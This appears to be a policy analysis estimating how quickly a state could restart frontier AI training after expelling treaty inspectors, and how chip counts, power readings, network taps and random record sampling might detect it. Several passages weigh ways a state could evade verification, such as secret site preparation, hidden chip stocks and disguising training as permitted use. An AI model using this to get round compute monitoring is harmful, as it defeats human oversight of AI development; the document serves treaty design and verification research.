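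The hardest failures to fix corrupt the numbers without stopping the machine. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by such failures to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion weights had jumped to enormous values.

A state could write recovery software in advance and keep it through a pause without much loss, but testing it properly requires a big cluster because some delays grow with size. Meta needed 17 seconds to set up the connections among 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds for 98,000. Large training runs can also strain the power supply. During the Llama 3 run, the chips' total power use sometimes rose or fell by tens of megawatts at once, which could be harder to manage at a site running on rented generators than on a strong grid.

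### People, and what they forget

The Swiss centre had years of experience with supercomputers but had never fully trained a large language model at this scale. Its campaign to train Apertus began in early 2025, and the model came out that September. The largest version, with 70 billion weights, took about three months and more than six million chip-hours to train. Coles and colleagues describe shared storage that delivered data unevenly, a custom part of the model that would not run with some versions of the software, and performance that varied widely between early production runs. The centre's engineers solved these problems, and their co-authors on the paper include staff from NVIDIA and from HPE, which built the supercomputer. A government under sanctions could not count on help from suppliers' engineers unless the supplier was domestic, as Huawei is in China.

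Training staff are harder to hide than code, but a government could employ them without raising much suspicion by having them run existing models, which takes some of the same skills. Suddenly moving well-known engineers to a remote site would be more suspicious.

No team has resumed frontier training after a long pause, so how fast a team would lose its skill is a matter of judgement. Written records can preserve some knowledge. *No Second Run* describes a team that kept shared records of every experiment, including why the failed ones failed, because its typical waste was investigating a question that somebody had settled weeks before. But records cannot replace people who can recognise a fault from a few odd readings and know whom to call. After five years, some of those people would have retired or moved to other work, and the rest would be out of practice.

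Small permitted runs would slow this loss of skills. The model in *No Second Run* uses only about three billion of its weights at a time, so training it took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per active weight for each token. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could approve a run of that size. A team that did one such run a year would keep most of its skills, although it would get no practice with 100,000 chips. Negotiators who want skills to fade would have to refuse such runs, which would hinder the legitimate research that the approval rule is meant to allow.

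### Starting from existing weights

The state could avoid much of this difficulty by further training a model it already holds. *No Second Run* reports that pre-training a model from scratch takes so much compute that most teams can make only one full attempt. A trial improvement to an existing model can take as little as 10 H100-hours, so a team can run tens or hundreds of them. Mistakes therefore waste much less compute, and a less experienced team can learn by trial and error. The Huawei-led work on DeepSeek's model used about 1,000 chips, a hundredth of the number at the site in the opening case.

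Further training keeps the size and design of the old model, so a state that wants a much larger one usually has to start again. The old model can still produce training data for the new one. *No Second Run* describes the 801 project, which had AI agents attempt 220,000 programming tasks and kept more than 100 billion tokens of checked work to train its own model. Under the MIRI draft, a state could produce such data during the pause, because this only requires running a finished model. Inspectors who watched the chips would see permitted work unless they also examined the model's output.

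Learning from a stronger model's answers works best for a state that is behind. Meta found that its smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, improved markedly when trained on data written by a more capable model. Training the largest model on its own output did not help and sometimes made it worse. Meta got around this by running the programs the model wrote and keeping only the solutions that passed the checks. The leading state could do the same for programming or mathematics, but this would be harder in subjects where no program can check the answer.

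A state without a strong model could start from openly released weights. In 2026 the best of these trail the leading closed models by perhaps six to eight months. Anyone may already have copies, and copying leaves no trace inspectors could find later. Governments can control closed weights more easily as long as nobody steals them, and whether to destroy them is a policy question. Weights do not decay in storage, but they become less valuable as methods improve.

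### How far AI agents can replace staff

If existing models stayed in use during the pause, as they would under the MIRI draft, the breakaway state would have AI agents throughout. Agents also keep their skills, so they would be most valuable to a team that has lost people. There is strong evidence that they can help with software engineering. According to IFP, Anthropic researchers have found that the company's models now significantly outperform humans at speeding up model training in a fixed time. In a more open-ended safety project lasting five to seven days, the models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23 per cent. Both results are Anthropic's own, and both tasks had a score that showed whether an attempt had worked.

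The 801 project tested agents in an actual training run. The agents searched the code history, settings and measurements for the causes of faults, and worked with the team to resolve five problems spanning data, software and settings in about a month. The team believes this kind of work can take months without agents. People still chose which faults to investigate first and approved the fixes to the data. The run also used less than 1/2,000 of the FLOP used to train Grok 4.

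Agents are weaker where they have seen few examples. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) finds that AI models almost never write working kernels for Huawei's chips at the first attempt, partly because little such code exists. Much of what they write compiles but gives wrong numbers, and the paper proposes an agent that tests and repairs it. *TrainBridge* (2026) uses agents to speed up training code that engineers have moved from Nvidia to Huawei chips, but its experiments use at most eight devices. Neither paper shows that agents could move a frontier run to a new type of chip.

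Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple model by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, projects that more than 99 per cent of research tasks will be automated by 2032, according to IFP. Epoch AI's tests had found no recent acceleration in AI progress as of August 2026, but this is weak evidence against using agents in a breakout, because the state needs them only to repeat known methods, not to discover new ones. Agents are limited more by physical work, such as replacing faulty chips, and by decisions that a team can test only by running a large cluster for weeks. In late 2026, agents could probably replace much of a team's programming and fault-finding staff, but not the few people who decide whether to continue, change or restart the run.

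### Weeks before the main run

The table estimates the time between having a working cluster and starting a main run that is likely to succeed. It assumes that the team prepared its code and data while others built the cluster, and that the team is training a new model from scratch.

| Team | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Practised laboratory, familiar chips | 1 to 4 | Judgement, from how long Meta's engineers took to trace hidden faults |
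| Practised laboratory, unfamiliar chips | 12 to 40 | DeepSeek's months of work on V4; the upper limit is judgement |
| Well-funded newcomer, familiar chips | 12 to 30 | Apertus and the 801 project; the allowance for larger scale is judgement |
| Team returning after five idle years, familiar chips | 4 to 16 | Judgement |

The Swiss campaign is the best guide for the newcomer. It took six to eight months, of which about three went into the main run, leaving three to five months, or roughly 13 to 22 weeks, for preparation and finishing. The upper limit of 30 weeks allows for a much larger cluster. The lower limit of 12 weeks assumes good advisers and heavy use of agents. The 801 team completed two pilots and a main run in three months, which suggests that 12 weeks is possible, though only at a small scale.

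A returning team should be faster than a newcomer because it has the old code, the records and some of the people. If the team had done approved runs every year, four weeks would be a reasonable estimate. If its chips, software and most of its staff had changed, 16 weeks could be too short. Any of these teams could still fail, as DeepSeek reportedly did with R2, and the ranges do not include the time needed to start again.

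Further training of a model the state already holds needs much less preparation. A practised laboratory could probably begin within days on familiar chips, and a newcomer within two to six weeks. Both figures are estimates based on judgement.

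## Add the stages in a worked estimate

Suppose a government expels the inspectors and sets out to do a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It did nothing forbidden before the expulsion. It uses an experienced laboratory that knows the chips, and it trains a new model from scratch. The chips may be in a site that can already train models, in a data centre that can only run finished models, or in storage with no site ready.

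### How long each stage takes

The table below gives each stage a minimum, a most likely and a maximum duration. This layout comes from *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, which uses it for every task in building a house. Installing drywall, for instance, takes at least three days, most likely four and at most six. GAO expects analysts to get these numbers by interviewing people who know the work. Nobody has carried out an AI breakout, so the numbers here come from commercial projects where a comparable one exists and from judgement where none does.

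| Stage (days) | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control of the chips | 1 | 2 | 3 | Assumed |
| Working cluster, intact training site | 1 | 7 | 19 | High value sourced (NVIDIA on Colossus); others assumed |
| Working cluster, site that only runs models | 19 | 92 | 150 | Sourced (NVIDIA, xAI, Epoch AI); their use for a refit is assumed |
| Working cluster, chips in storage and no site | 122 | 240 | 395 | Low and high sourced (Colossus and Abilene); central assumed |
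| Prepare the main run | 7 | 14 | 28 | Assumed |
| Main run | 100 | 145 | 190 | FLOP total sourced (Epoch AI); share of peak speed assumed at 56, 40 and 30 per cent |

The low value for the main run is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, though Epoch AI warns that this estimate rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. The high value assumes 30 per cent of peak, the share used in an example in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The table includes reinforcement learning in the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes the estimated time too short if the chips run much more slowly during that stage.

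The 395-day estimate for building a site from nothing assumes that the government jumps the queue for power. The average wait in the United States is four years, according to an industry estimate cited in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). The government also doesn't need to order chips, whereas companies that buy tens of thousands of them wait roughly half a year for delivery, Epoch AI estimates.

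If each stage starts only when the previous one ends, the central values add up to about 170 days at the intact site, 255 at the site that only runs models, and 400 with no site. But a state in a hurry would start some stages before earlier ones ended.

### Training while the chips are still arriving

Technicians connect chips in batches, and a batch can start work before the next one arrives, as happened at Colossus. Epoch AI also believes developers can add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run with some engineering effort.

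At 40 per cent of peak performance, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 14.5 million chip-days, or 145 days on 100,000 chips. If technicians connect 1,000 chips a day, a little slower than xAI's claimed pace for its second 100,000, they need 100 days to connect them all. If training starts only then, the run ends after 100 + 145 = 245 days.

If every chip starts training on the day it is connected, an average of 50,000 chips work during those 100 days and complete 5 million chip-days. The remaining 9.5 million take the full cluster another 95 days, and the run ends after about 195. Overlap therefore saves 50 days, half of the installation time. The rule holds for any stock, as long as the run is too big to finish before the last chip is in place:

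finish time = installation time ÷ 2 + run length on the full cluster

A state with more than 100,000 chips could keep adding them until the run ended. The number of working chips then grows in a straight line, and the work done grows with the square of the time:

finish time = √(2 × total FLOP ÷ (chips added per day × daily FLOP per chip))

With the same numbers, this is the square root of about 28,900, or 170 days. By then, 170,000 chips are training. The table repeats the calculation for the slower pace at OpenAI's Abilene site.

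| Days until the run ends | 1,000 chips a day | 550 chips a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for all 100,000 chips | 245 | 327 |
| Train as the 100,000 arrive | 195 | 236 |
| Train as they arrive, with no limit on chips | 170 | 229 |

The formulas ignore the slowdown from adding chips during a run. Most companies still stop a run to change the number of chips, then restart it from a saved copy, according to *LiveR* (2026), which reports that just starting and warming up 32 chips can take nearly a minute. Reshaping the saved copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes about two minutes, and the time is proportional to the model's size, according to *DynaTrain* (2026). At that rate, a model with two trillion weights would need about an hour. But even if the state lost an hour every day for 100 days, the total would be only about 200,000 chip-days, or two days on the full cluster.

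Newer software reduces this loss further. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that when a group of chips fails, Google's system loses tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, then keeps training at about 97 per cent of normal speed until the group returns. The chips spent 93.4 per cent of the whole run computing. However, losing and regaining a few groups is much easier than growing a hundredfold, and direct tests of growth are tiny by comparison. *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports no significant effect on training loss when a run doubled from two machines to four.

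Lower efficiency during the growth period would delay the run more than the restarts would. Efficiency would be lower because new chips fail more often and engineers choose settings to suit a full cluster. If the chips reached only 30 per cent of peak during the first 100 days, the state would do a quarter less work in that time and finish about 12 days later.

In the first 30 days, the earliest chips would complete only 450,000 chip-days, about 3 per cent of the run. A state that used that month for pilots and tests instead would finish only four or five days later. Preparation therefore adds very little to the total, except for the time needed to fix faults that appear only when all the chips work together.

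The next table applies both kinds of overlap to the central values. For the state with no site, it assumes that technicians install the chips during the last 100 of the 240 construction days. An intact site needs no installation, so its total does not change. All figures are rounded to the nearest five days.

| Starting condition | All low values | All central values | All high values | Central values with overlap |
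|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact training site | 110 | 170 | 240 | 170 |
| Site that only runs models | 125 | 255 | 370 | 200 |
| Chips in storage, no site | 230 | 400 | 615 | 340 |

With overlap between stages, the totals range from about five and a half to eleven months. *Agreements Have a Clock* gets a similar range by a very different method, a model of research speed and of how fast ideas spread from the leading country to the other. In its model, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, or 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The similarity is weak support for the totals here, because the 12 months are an input taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario.

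### Which inputs matter most

Each row below starts from the 200-day estimate for the site that only runs models and changes a single input.

| Input | Values tried | Total in days | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target size | 5 × 10²⁵ or 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 65 or 435 | 370 |
| Number of chips | 1 million with ten installation crews, or 50,000 with one | 65 or 325 | 260 |
| Starting condition | Intact site, or storage with no site | 170 or 340 | 170 |
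| Secret preparation | Refit finished before the expulsion, or not begun | 145 or 200 after the expulsion | 55 |

Target size has the largest effect, and outsiders know it poorly. The larger value is Nesov's unconfirmed estimate for the biggest models of 2026. The smaller one is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, which runs up to 2 × 10²⁶. Matching that model would take a state 65 days at the bottom of the range and 115 at the top, so an analyst who knew everything about the site could still be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

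More chips help little unless technicians can connect them quickly. A state with a million chips and one crew installing 1,000 a day would finish in about 175 days, only 25 days sooner than with 100,000 chips. With ten crews, it would finish in about 65. Having only 50,000 chips adds much more time, because the run takes 290 days once they are all connected. A company would hesitate to start a run that long. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible commercial run at about nine months, because a rival that waited for better chips and methods would overtake anyone training for longer. If the pause had stopped progress in chips and methods, the breakaway state would have no reason to wait.

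Secret preparation comes last only because refitting this site is fairly quick. If a state with its chips in storage secretly built a complete site and installed the chips before the expulsion, it would cut the remaining time from 340 days to 145. The 195 days saved are more than the whole range across starting conditions. If the agreement allowed empty data centres, building the site would not be a forbidden step, and breakout time itself would be shorter.

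The order also changes with the size of the stock. On a million chips, the Grok 4 run would take only about two weeks. A state that seized the chips at an intact site could finish in about five weeks, including control, testing and preparation. If the chips were in a warehouse, the state would first need a site of more than a gigawatt, which could take years to build. At that scale, the starting condition would matter far more than the target size, so negotiators would gain more time by controlling sites and power than by arguing about a FLOP limit.

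### An intact site and existing weights

The total falls to weeks if the state trains an existing model further instead of starting a new one. Analysts should normally assume it can. The weights of the best openly released models take up about one terabyte (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*), and once other states know a model exists, its owner may have no way to prove it has deleted every copy.

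Suppose the laboratory takes two days to gain control of an intact site, seven to test it and three to prepare. It then uses 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, ten times the upper estimate for such training in 2025. At 8 per cent of the chips' peak performance, the share assumed earlier for this kind of training, this takes about 14 days. The total is just under four weeks. With 10²⁴ FLOP and the shortest time for each earlier stage, the total is less than a week.

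Whether "weeks" is right depends on how much further training the state needs. At 8 per cent of peak, 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning takes 145 days, as long as the complete Grok 4 run at 40 per cent. Nobody can predict how much a given amount of this training will improve a model. A few weeks might be enough for a state that only wanted to improve its existing model at tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, but a state that wanted a clear lead over every other country might need to train a new, larger model.

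*AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes closing this shortcut by destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. Its author concedes that states could still start from the best openly released weights. Barnett's point about hidden copies is a more serious problem, because a government that kept one copy would have a breakout time of weeks while everyone else assumed it was months.

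### Common errors

Adding up stages that run in parallel overestimates breakout time. For the site that only runs models, the stages add up to 255 days, but the estimate that accounts for overlap is 200 days. A government that planned its response around the larger number would have 55 fewer days than it expected.

The opposite error comes from stages that must all be ready before the next one can start. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* notes that the latest of several parallel tasks sets the date. Suppose a new site needs generators, chillers and network switches, and each has an even chance of being ready by day 120. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are ready by then is one in eight, so the state will probably miss a 120-day estimate. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* warns that any task may end up determining the finish date, so it is hard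 to tell which will be last without a simulation.

Adding the median of each stage does not give the median of the total either. Suppose a project has four consecutive stages, and each has a 70 per cent chance of taking 30 days and otherwise takes 90. Each stage has a median of 30 days, so the medians add up to 120. But the chance that all four stages take 30 days is only 24 per cent, and the median total is 180 days. Real projects are skewed in the same way, because a stage can overrun by months but can't finish months early. In a breakout, the worst overrun is a failed training run. If the laboratory had to start again halfway through, it would lose more than 70 days.

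*How To Make Your Cost Estimate* (Book, 2004) describes the usual remedy for cost estimates, which also works for durations. The analyst gives each stage a probability distribution, and a computer draws a random value for every stage, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of totals. Book adds that the analyst must also estimate how the stages are correlated.

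The stage durations are correlated, because a state with a team like xAI's would be fast at every stage and one without experienced engineers would be slow throughout. For the state with no site, the low values add up to 230 days and the high values to 615. If the stages were independent and each followed a triangular distribution between its low and high values, the total would have an 80% chance of falling between roughly 340 and 490 days. Correlation makes totals near 230 or 615 days more likely than that calculation implies, and the short totals are the greater concern for other governments.

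Quoting one number hides all of this. *AI Breakout Time* argues for a target of two to three years, measured to dangerous abilities instead of to the end of a run, because its author wants to be confident that the true time is at least one year. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. The target is a judgement, as stated in the post, but the reasoning is sound for any measure of breakout time. A government choosing a single planning figure should take it from the fast end of the range. For the intact site, that means about 110 days instead of 170, or a few weeks if the state already has a strong model.

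An estimate that starts the clock at the announcement can understate breakout time, because preparation can begin long before a state leaves an agreement. A fixed expiry date encourages early preparation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that developers who were confident an agreement would not be renewed could spend its last months getting ready. Commercial build times can also leave out early stages. xAI's 122 days for Colossus cover the construction of the site, so an analyst who used them for a state that still had to order its chips would miss about half a year of waiting. In the worked example, a state that refitted its site under a pretext would finish 145 days after expelling the inspectors, although its breakout had taken 200 days or more.

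## Estimate how soon inspectors would know

The IAEA bases how often it checks nuclear material on how quickly a state could turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its safeguards glossary gives each kind of material a conversion time and a corresponding detection goal, which is the longest time that should pass between a state removing a bomb's worth of material and inspectors finding out.

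| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| The same materials inside spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals are longer for materials that take longer to convert, but they leave little or no warning. A state could make bomb parts from diverted uranium metal in ten days, so an inspector who just met the one-month goal would find out about three weeks too late. More frequent visits would presumably have cost more than member states would accept. The goals make discovery likely enough to deter a state, but they don't guarantee time to stop one that diverts material anyway.

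For AI chips, breakout time replaces conversion time, and the detection goal has to be much shorter than the breakout time to give other governments time to act. The next table uses the fastest estimates from the worked example with 100,000 H100-equivalents and assumes each detection goal is a quarter of the breakout time.

| Starting condition | Fastest breakout | Detection goal | First visible step |
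|---|---|---|---|
| Intact site, further training of an existing model | Under a week | Under 2 days | Different software on the same chips |
| Intact site, new model | 110 days | 4 weeks | Different software on the same chips |
| Site that only runs models | 125 days | 1 month | New switches and cables |
| Chips in storage, no site | 230 days | 2 months | Broken seals, moving racks, building work |

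The fastest breakout, from an intact training site, also has the least visible first step, because engineers only load different software and the building looks the same. Inspectors there would need to check every day what the chips are computing. A monthly visit might be enough for a warehouse, since a state emptying one has to break seals, move heavy equipment and fit out a building. If the warehouse is near a finished but empty data centre, the detection goal should fall from two months to one, because the state would skip most of the construction.

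### When a state expels the inspectors

In an overt breakout, other governments have their first evidence within hours. Inspectors report that guards have turned them away, cameras stop transmitting, and if the chips were serving customers, the customers notice too. Deciding what the evidence means takes longer, and it happens in three steps:

- A signal is an observation that would be odd if the state were complying, such as a broken seal.
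- A confirmed finding means that inspectors or intelligence agencies have ruled out the innocent explanations.
- An agreed conclusion means that the governments that would have to act accept that a breakout is under way.

Detection delay ends only with the agreed conclusion.

Inspectors can be absent from a site for innocent reasons. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in early July 2025, after the bombing, and a fire or a cyberattack could also empty a data centre. A state breaking out could claim any of these during the five days the MIRI draft allows for an answer. Power use is probably the best quick test. If a site with 100,000 H100s still draws its full 155 MW while serving no customers, the chips are doing something else. Foreign governments may be able to see the heat from its cooling equipment, so they could reach a confirmed finding within days.

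Intent is harder to judge. Iran openly exceeded the limits of its nuclear deal for years while it bargained over sanctions. A state might also expel AI inspectors to gain bargaining leverage, and for the first few weeks this would look much like a breakout. Even when nobody disputes the facts, governments can be slow. After North Korea broke its first seals, the IAEA's board took 53 days to refer the matter to the Security Council. A reasonable assumption is a delay of one week if the parties have agreed in advance on what counts as a breakout, and seven or eight weeks if they haven't.

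### What inspectors can check at a declared site

Covert diversion is harder to detect because the inspectors remain in place and the state gives them a plausible account of its work. An occasional visit shows only what was there that day. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, unnamed sources describe data centres in Southeast Asia that passed an inspection before smugglers took the servers to China. Nvidia disputed the story. Whether or not it is true, it shows why an agreement would need inspectors who stay at working sites, as in the MIRI draft, and unannounced visits to warehouses.

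Counting chips shows whether any are missing. Inspectors would record each server's serial number, seal the stored servers and compare the totals with the manufacturers' sales records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) notes that nuclear inspectors already use similar accounts, identifiers and seals. Its rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. A warehouse would need a count about once a month to meet its two-month goal. Inspectors could count a working site less often if cameras covered the doors, but the counts would not show what the chips were doing.

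Continuous power readings could reveal that a whole site had switched from serving customers to training. A training run can make the load swing by tens of megawatts at once, as Meta's Llama 3 run did, whereas thousands of separate customer requests should keep it steadier. Ordinary variation would hide a small diversion, since a thousand H100s use about 1.5 MW, or 1 per cent of the power at a 100,000-chip site. It is unclear whether power readings can distinguish training from heavy permitted use when the operator is trying to disguise the training.

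To learn what the chips compute, inspectors would need records of the work itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes network taps, devices that copy the traffic to and from the servers. The copy could show each pass of data through a model, which hardware performed it, and when. Because the traffic contains customers' messages and business secrets, the operator would keep the copy and give the inspectors only a hash, a short code calculated from the data. If anyone later altered the data, the hash would no longer match.

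The inspectors could then request a random set of records from the operator. A secure machine would repeat the recorded work and report whether the results matched, without revealing anything else. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because several different machines would repeat the work and check one another. Baker's proposal relies more on mechanisms built into the chips, which would take longer to add to chips already sold.

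The weak point is repeating the work exactly. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the proposal, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, argues that engineers have shown exact repetition only for one model answering requests. Across a whole fleet, every program, chip kernel and data pipeline would have to behave identically each time, and any software update could break this without warning. The objection is serious, but it may overstate the difficulty. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, reports that software for repeatable training makes its runs only about 5 per cent slower. But repeatability is easier to achieve in one company that wants it than across a fleet whose owner may not want it.

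The working paper also suggests wiping the servers' memory at intervals, so that a forbidden run could not carry its progress from one day to the next. In a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping a single rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. A site could not wipe its servers often if it lost a day of work each time.

### A worked sampling example

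Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, and each server produces one sealed record a day. The state secretly uses 1 per cent of the servers, or 1,000 chips, to train an existing model further. At 8 per cent of peak speed, these chips need about two weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on retraining existing models.

Inspectors choose records at random after the operator has sealed them. Each record has a 1 per cent chance of coming from the forbidden work, so the chance that all the records opened in a day are innocent is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each record. The expected number of days until inspectors open a forbidden record is:

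expected delay = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99ⁿ), where n is the number of records opened each day

| Records opened each day | Expected delay | Chance of finding forbidden work within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 days | 13% |
| 10 | 10.5 days | 76% |
| 100 | 1.6 days | Over 99.9% |

Inspectors who check ten records a day would see less than 0.1 per cent of the site's output, but they would probably detect the run before it ended. If they checked a hundred a day, they would detect it almost at once. The same arithmetic applies to chip counts. If 1 per cent of the servers in a large warehouse are missing, inspectors who look for 299 randomly chosen serial numbers have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

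The state would gain nothing by using fewer chips. With 500 chips instead of 1,000, each record the inspectors open is half as likely to expose the run, but the run takes twice as long, so they would open the same expected number of forbidden records before it ended.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every forbidden record they open. If they recognised only half, the expected delay at ten records a day would double to about 20 days, and the run would have about an even chance of finishing before they detected it. The sample covers only servers whose traffic the taps record.

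False alarms are the main drawback of checking more often. Suppose one legitimate record in a thousand fails to repeat exactly because of a software fault. At ten records a day, inspectors would have about four false alarms a year. At a hundred a day, they would have about 36, which would take about 36 weeks to resolve at a week each. They could save time by opening more records from the same server, because a random fault would probably not recur and a forbidden job would. This would not help after a faulty software update, which could make hundreds of legitimate servers fail the check at once.

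### Sites that nobody declared

The nuclear record is much better for declared sites than for hidden ones. Baker compares the inspection systems for treaties that prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. The strongest widely used system of each kind has had no known major failure. But there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the record would not include a violation that nobody noticed. An older system against the spread of weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Other governments discovered the secret weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced a weapon.

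The IAEA depends heavily on national intelligence agencies to learn of secret sites. The agencies volunteer tips from spies and satellites, which inspectors then investigate. An AI agreement would probably have to work the same way.

Satellites can reveal a hidden data centre while a state is building it or adding cooling. Construction takes at least four months, so one image a month of each suspicious area should be enough, though analysts would see less if the state reused a factory. Estimating how many chips are inside is much harder. Epoch AI warns that its estimates of a site's cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and that sites below 100 MW are easier to miss. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents of the newest chips would be well below 100 MW.

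Informants could reveal things that images cannot show, such as the purpose of a building. A large covert project would need hundreds of engineers and technicians, any of whom might talk. But nobody can predict when an informant will come forward, and other governments took five years to learn of Iraq's crash programme. Analysts should not assign this method an average delay, because the possible delays range from days to never.

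Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000 of these. If the median is right, about 360,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 2 per cent of the world's stock, are publicly unaccounted for, though intelligence agencies may know about some of them.

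A country's total is easier to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one from purchases and one from the computing that Chinese models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Ownership and location data gave a range of one to three million, so the two estimates suggest that the lower figure misses many chips. With a good total, inspectors would know roughly how many chips to look for, but they would still have to find the buildings that hold them.

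### Plan A and its covert project

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) has the most detailed public estimate of what a state could hide. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development until 2040 and monitor each other's chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how this would work in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design or make them. They would trace existing chips through customer records and move them all to data centres that the other side could audit. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop, so inspectors might at first have to rely on visiting sites and counting chips.

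The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander applies this figure first to all existing chips and then to China's alone. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 per cent is 300,000, enough to finish a run of Grok 4's size in about 48 days if they formed one cluster. If China has one to three million, the missing chips number 15,000 to 45,000, and the same run would take between eleven months and more than two and a half years. Applying the figure to the world stock is safer, because the project's range for what China could divert, 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, is a share of the world's computing power.

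Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is more optimistic about how much computing would be easy to find. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says large data centres, which governments could declare, hold about 99 per cent of the computing that matters for AI. He expects the first monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion and later equipment to add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. But the 86 sites Epoch AI tracks hold only about 44 per cent of the total. If Kokotajlo is right, the rest is mostly in large sites that Epoch AI has not listed, and whoever compiles a register would have to find them.

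Alexander reports that a covert project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is much longer than 48 days because it includes developing an AI able to improve itself rapidly, which takes years of experiments and many training runs. The scenario's covert programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has about 200 million. It could repeat the Grok 4 run in about a month, but the permitted models would already be far ahead of Grok 4.

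In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member estimates about a 10 per cent chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes much weaker by then. A project could also escape detection but be too slow to reach that level, so an analyst can't derive the chance of staying hidden, or a detection delay, from the 10 per cent figure. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

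One reader asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years for work that the scenario's open race completes in about one year. A member of the team replied that computing power drives most progress and the hidden project would have very little of it. Another objection is that the scenario requires companies to publish their research, so a covert team could copy every new method. The team concedes that some methods would leak, and says this is a main reason its plan relies on more chips for progress and tries to slow improvements in algorithms.

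Other critics think someone might discover a method that needs far fewer chips. The team answers that such jumps have been rare and that researchers have long looked for brain-like designs without success. That may be right about the past, but the agreement would have to last more than a decade.

In the discussion of the scenario, one reader proposed dismantling the chip industry instead. The AI Futures Project replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under the team's plan but might gain a lot under a full shutdown, because the project could keep improving its algorithms for years while negotiations continued. The reader put the probability that espionage would uncover such a project above 70 per cent, and thought that most chips fail after about five years, which would shrink a hidden stock that the state could not replace. The team's point matters for a pause on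 frontier training, in which the permitted models stop improving and a small hidden project has years to overtake them. Plan A's estimate of more than a decade should therefore not reassure governments that choose a pause.

### From a signal to an agreed conclusion

The next table combines the steps. The sampling figure comes from the worked example. For an overt breakout, the five days come from the MIRI draft and the slowest agreement comes from the North Korean case. The other figures are assumptions.

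| Case | Signal | Confirmed finding | Agreed conclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt breakout | Under 1 day | 1 to 5 days | 1 to 7 weeks | 1 to 8 weeks |
| Forbidden work at a declared site, ten records checked a day | About 10 days | 1 to 4 weeks | 2 to 8 weeks | 1 to 3 months |
| Chips taken from storage, monthly checks | Up to 30 days | 1 to 2 weeks | 2 to 8 weeks | 1 to 3 months |
| Hidden site | Months, years or never | 1 to 6 months | 2 to 8 weeks | Several months at best |

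Governments take longer to agree that a state has done forbidden work at a declared site than that it has expelled inspectors, because the evidence is technical and the state can dispute it. Inspectors would have to explain why a recorded computation could not be reproduced, and the state would blame a software update. If earlier alarms had proved false, other governments would be slower to believe this one. In several of the failure scenarios in Plan A, the monitoring works but officials explain the alarm away.

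A critic in the Plan A discussion imagined how this might happen. Academics warn an American agency of 200 people that an Indian model seems to have improved suspiciously. The agency is also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and harm to fish. A month later a worrying technical report arrives, and the agency takes another month to call the president. The story is about a new training method rather than missing chips, but the same officials would probably handle both.

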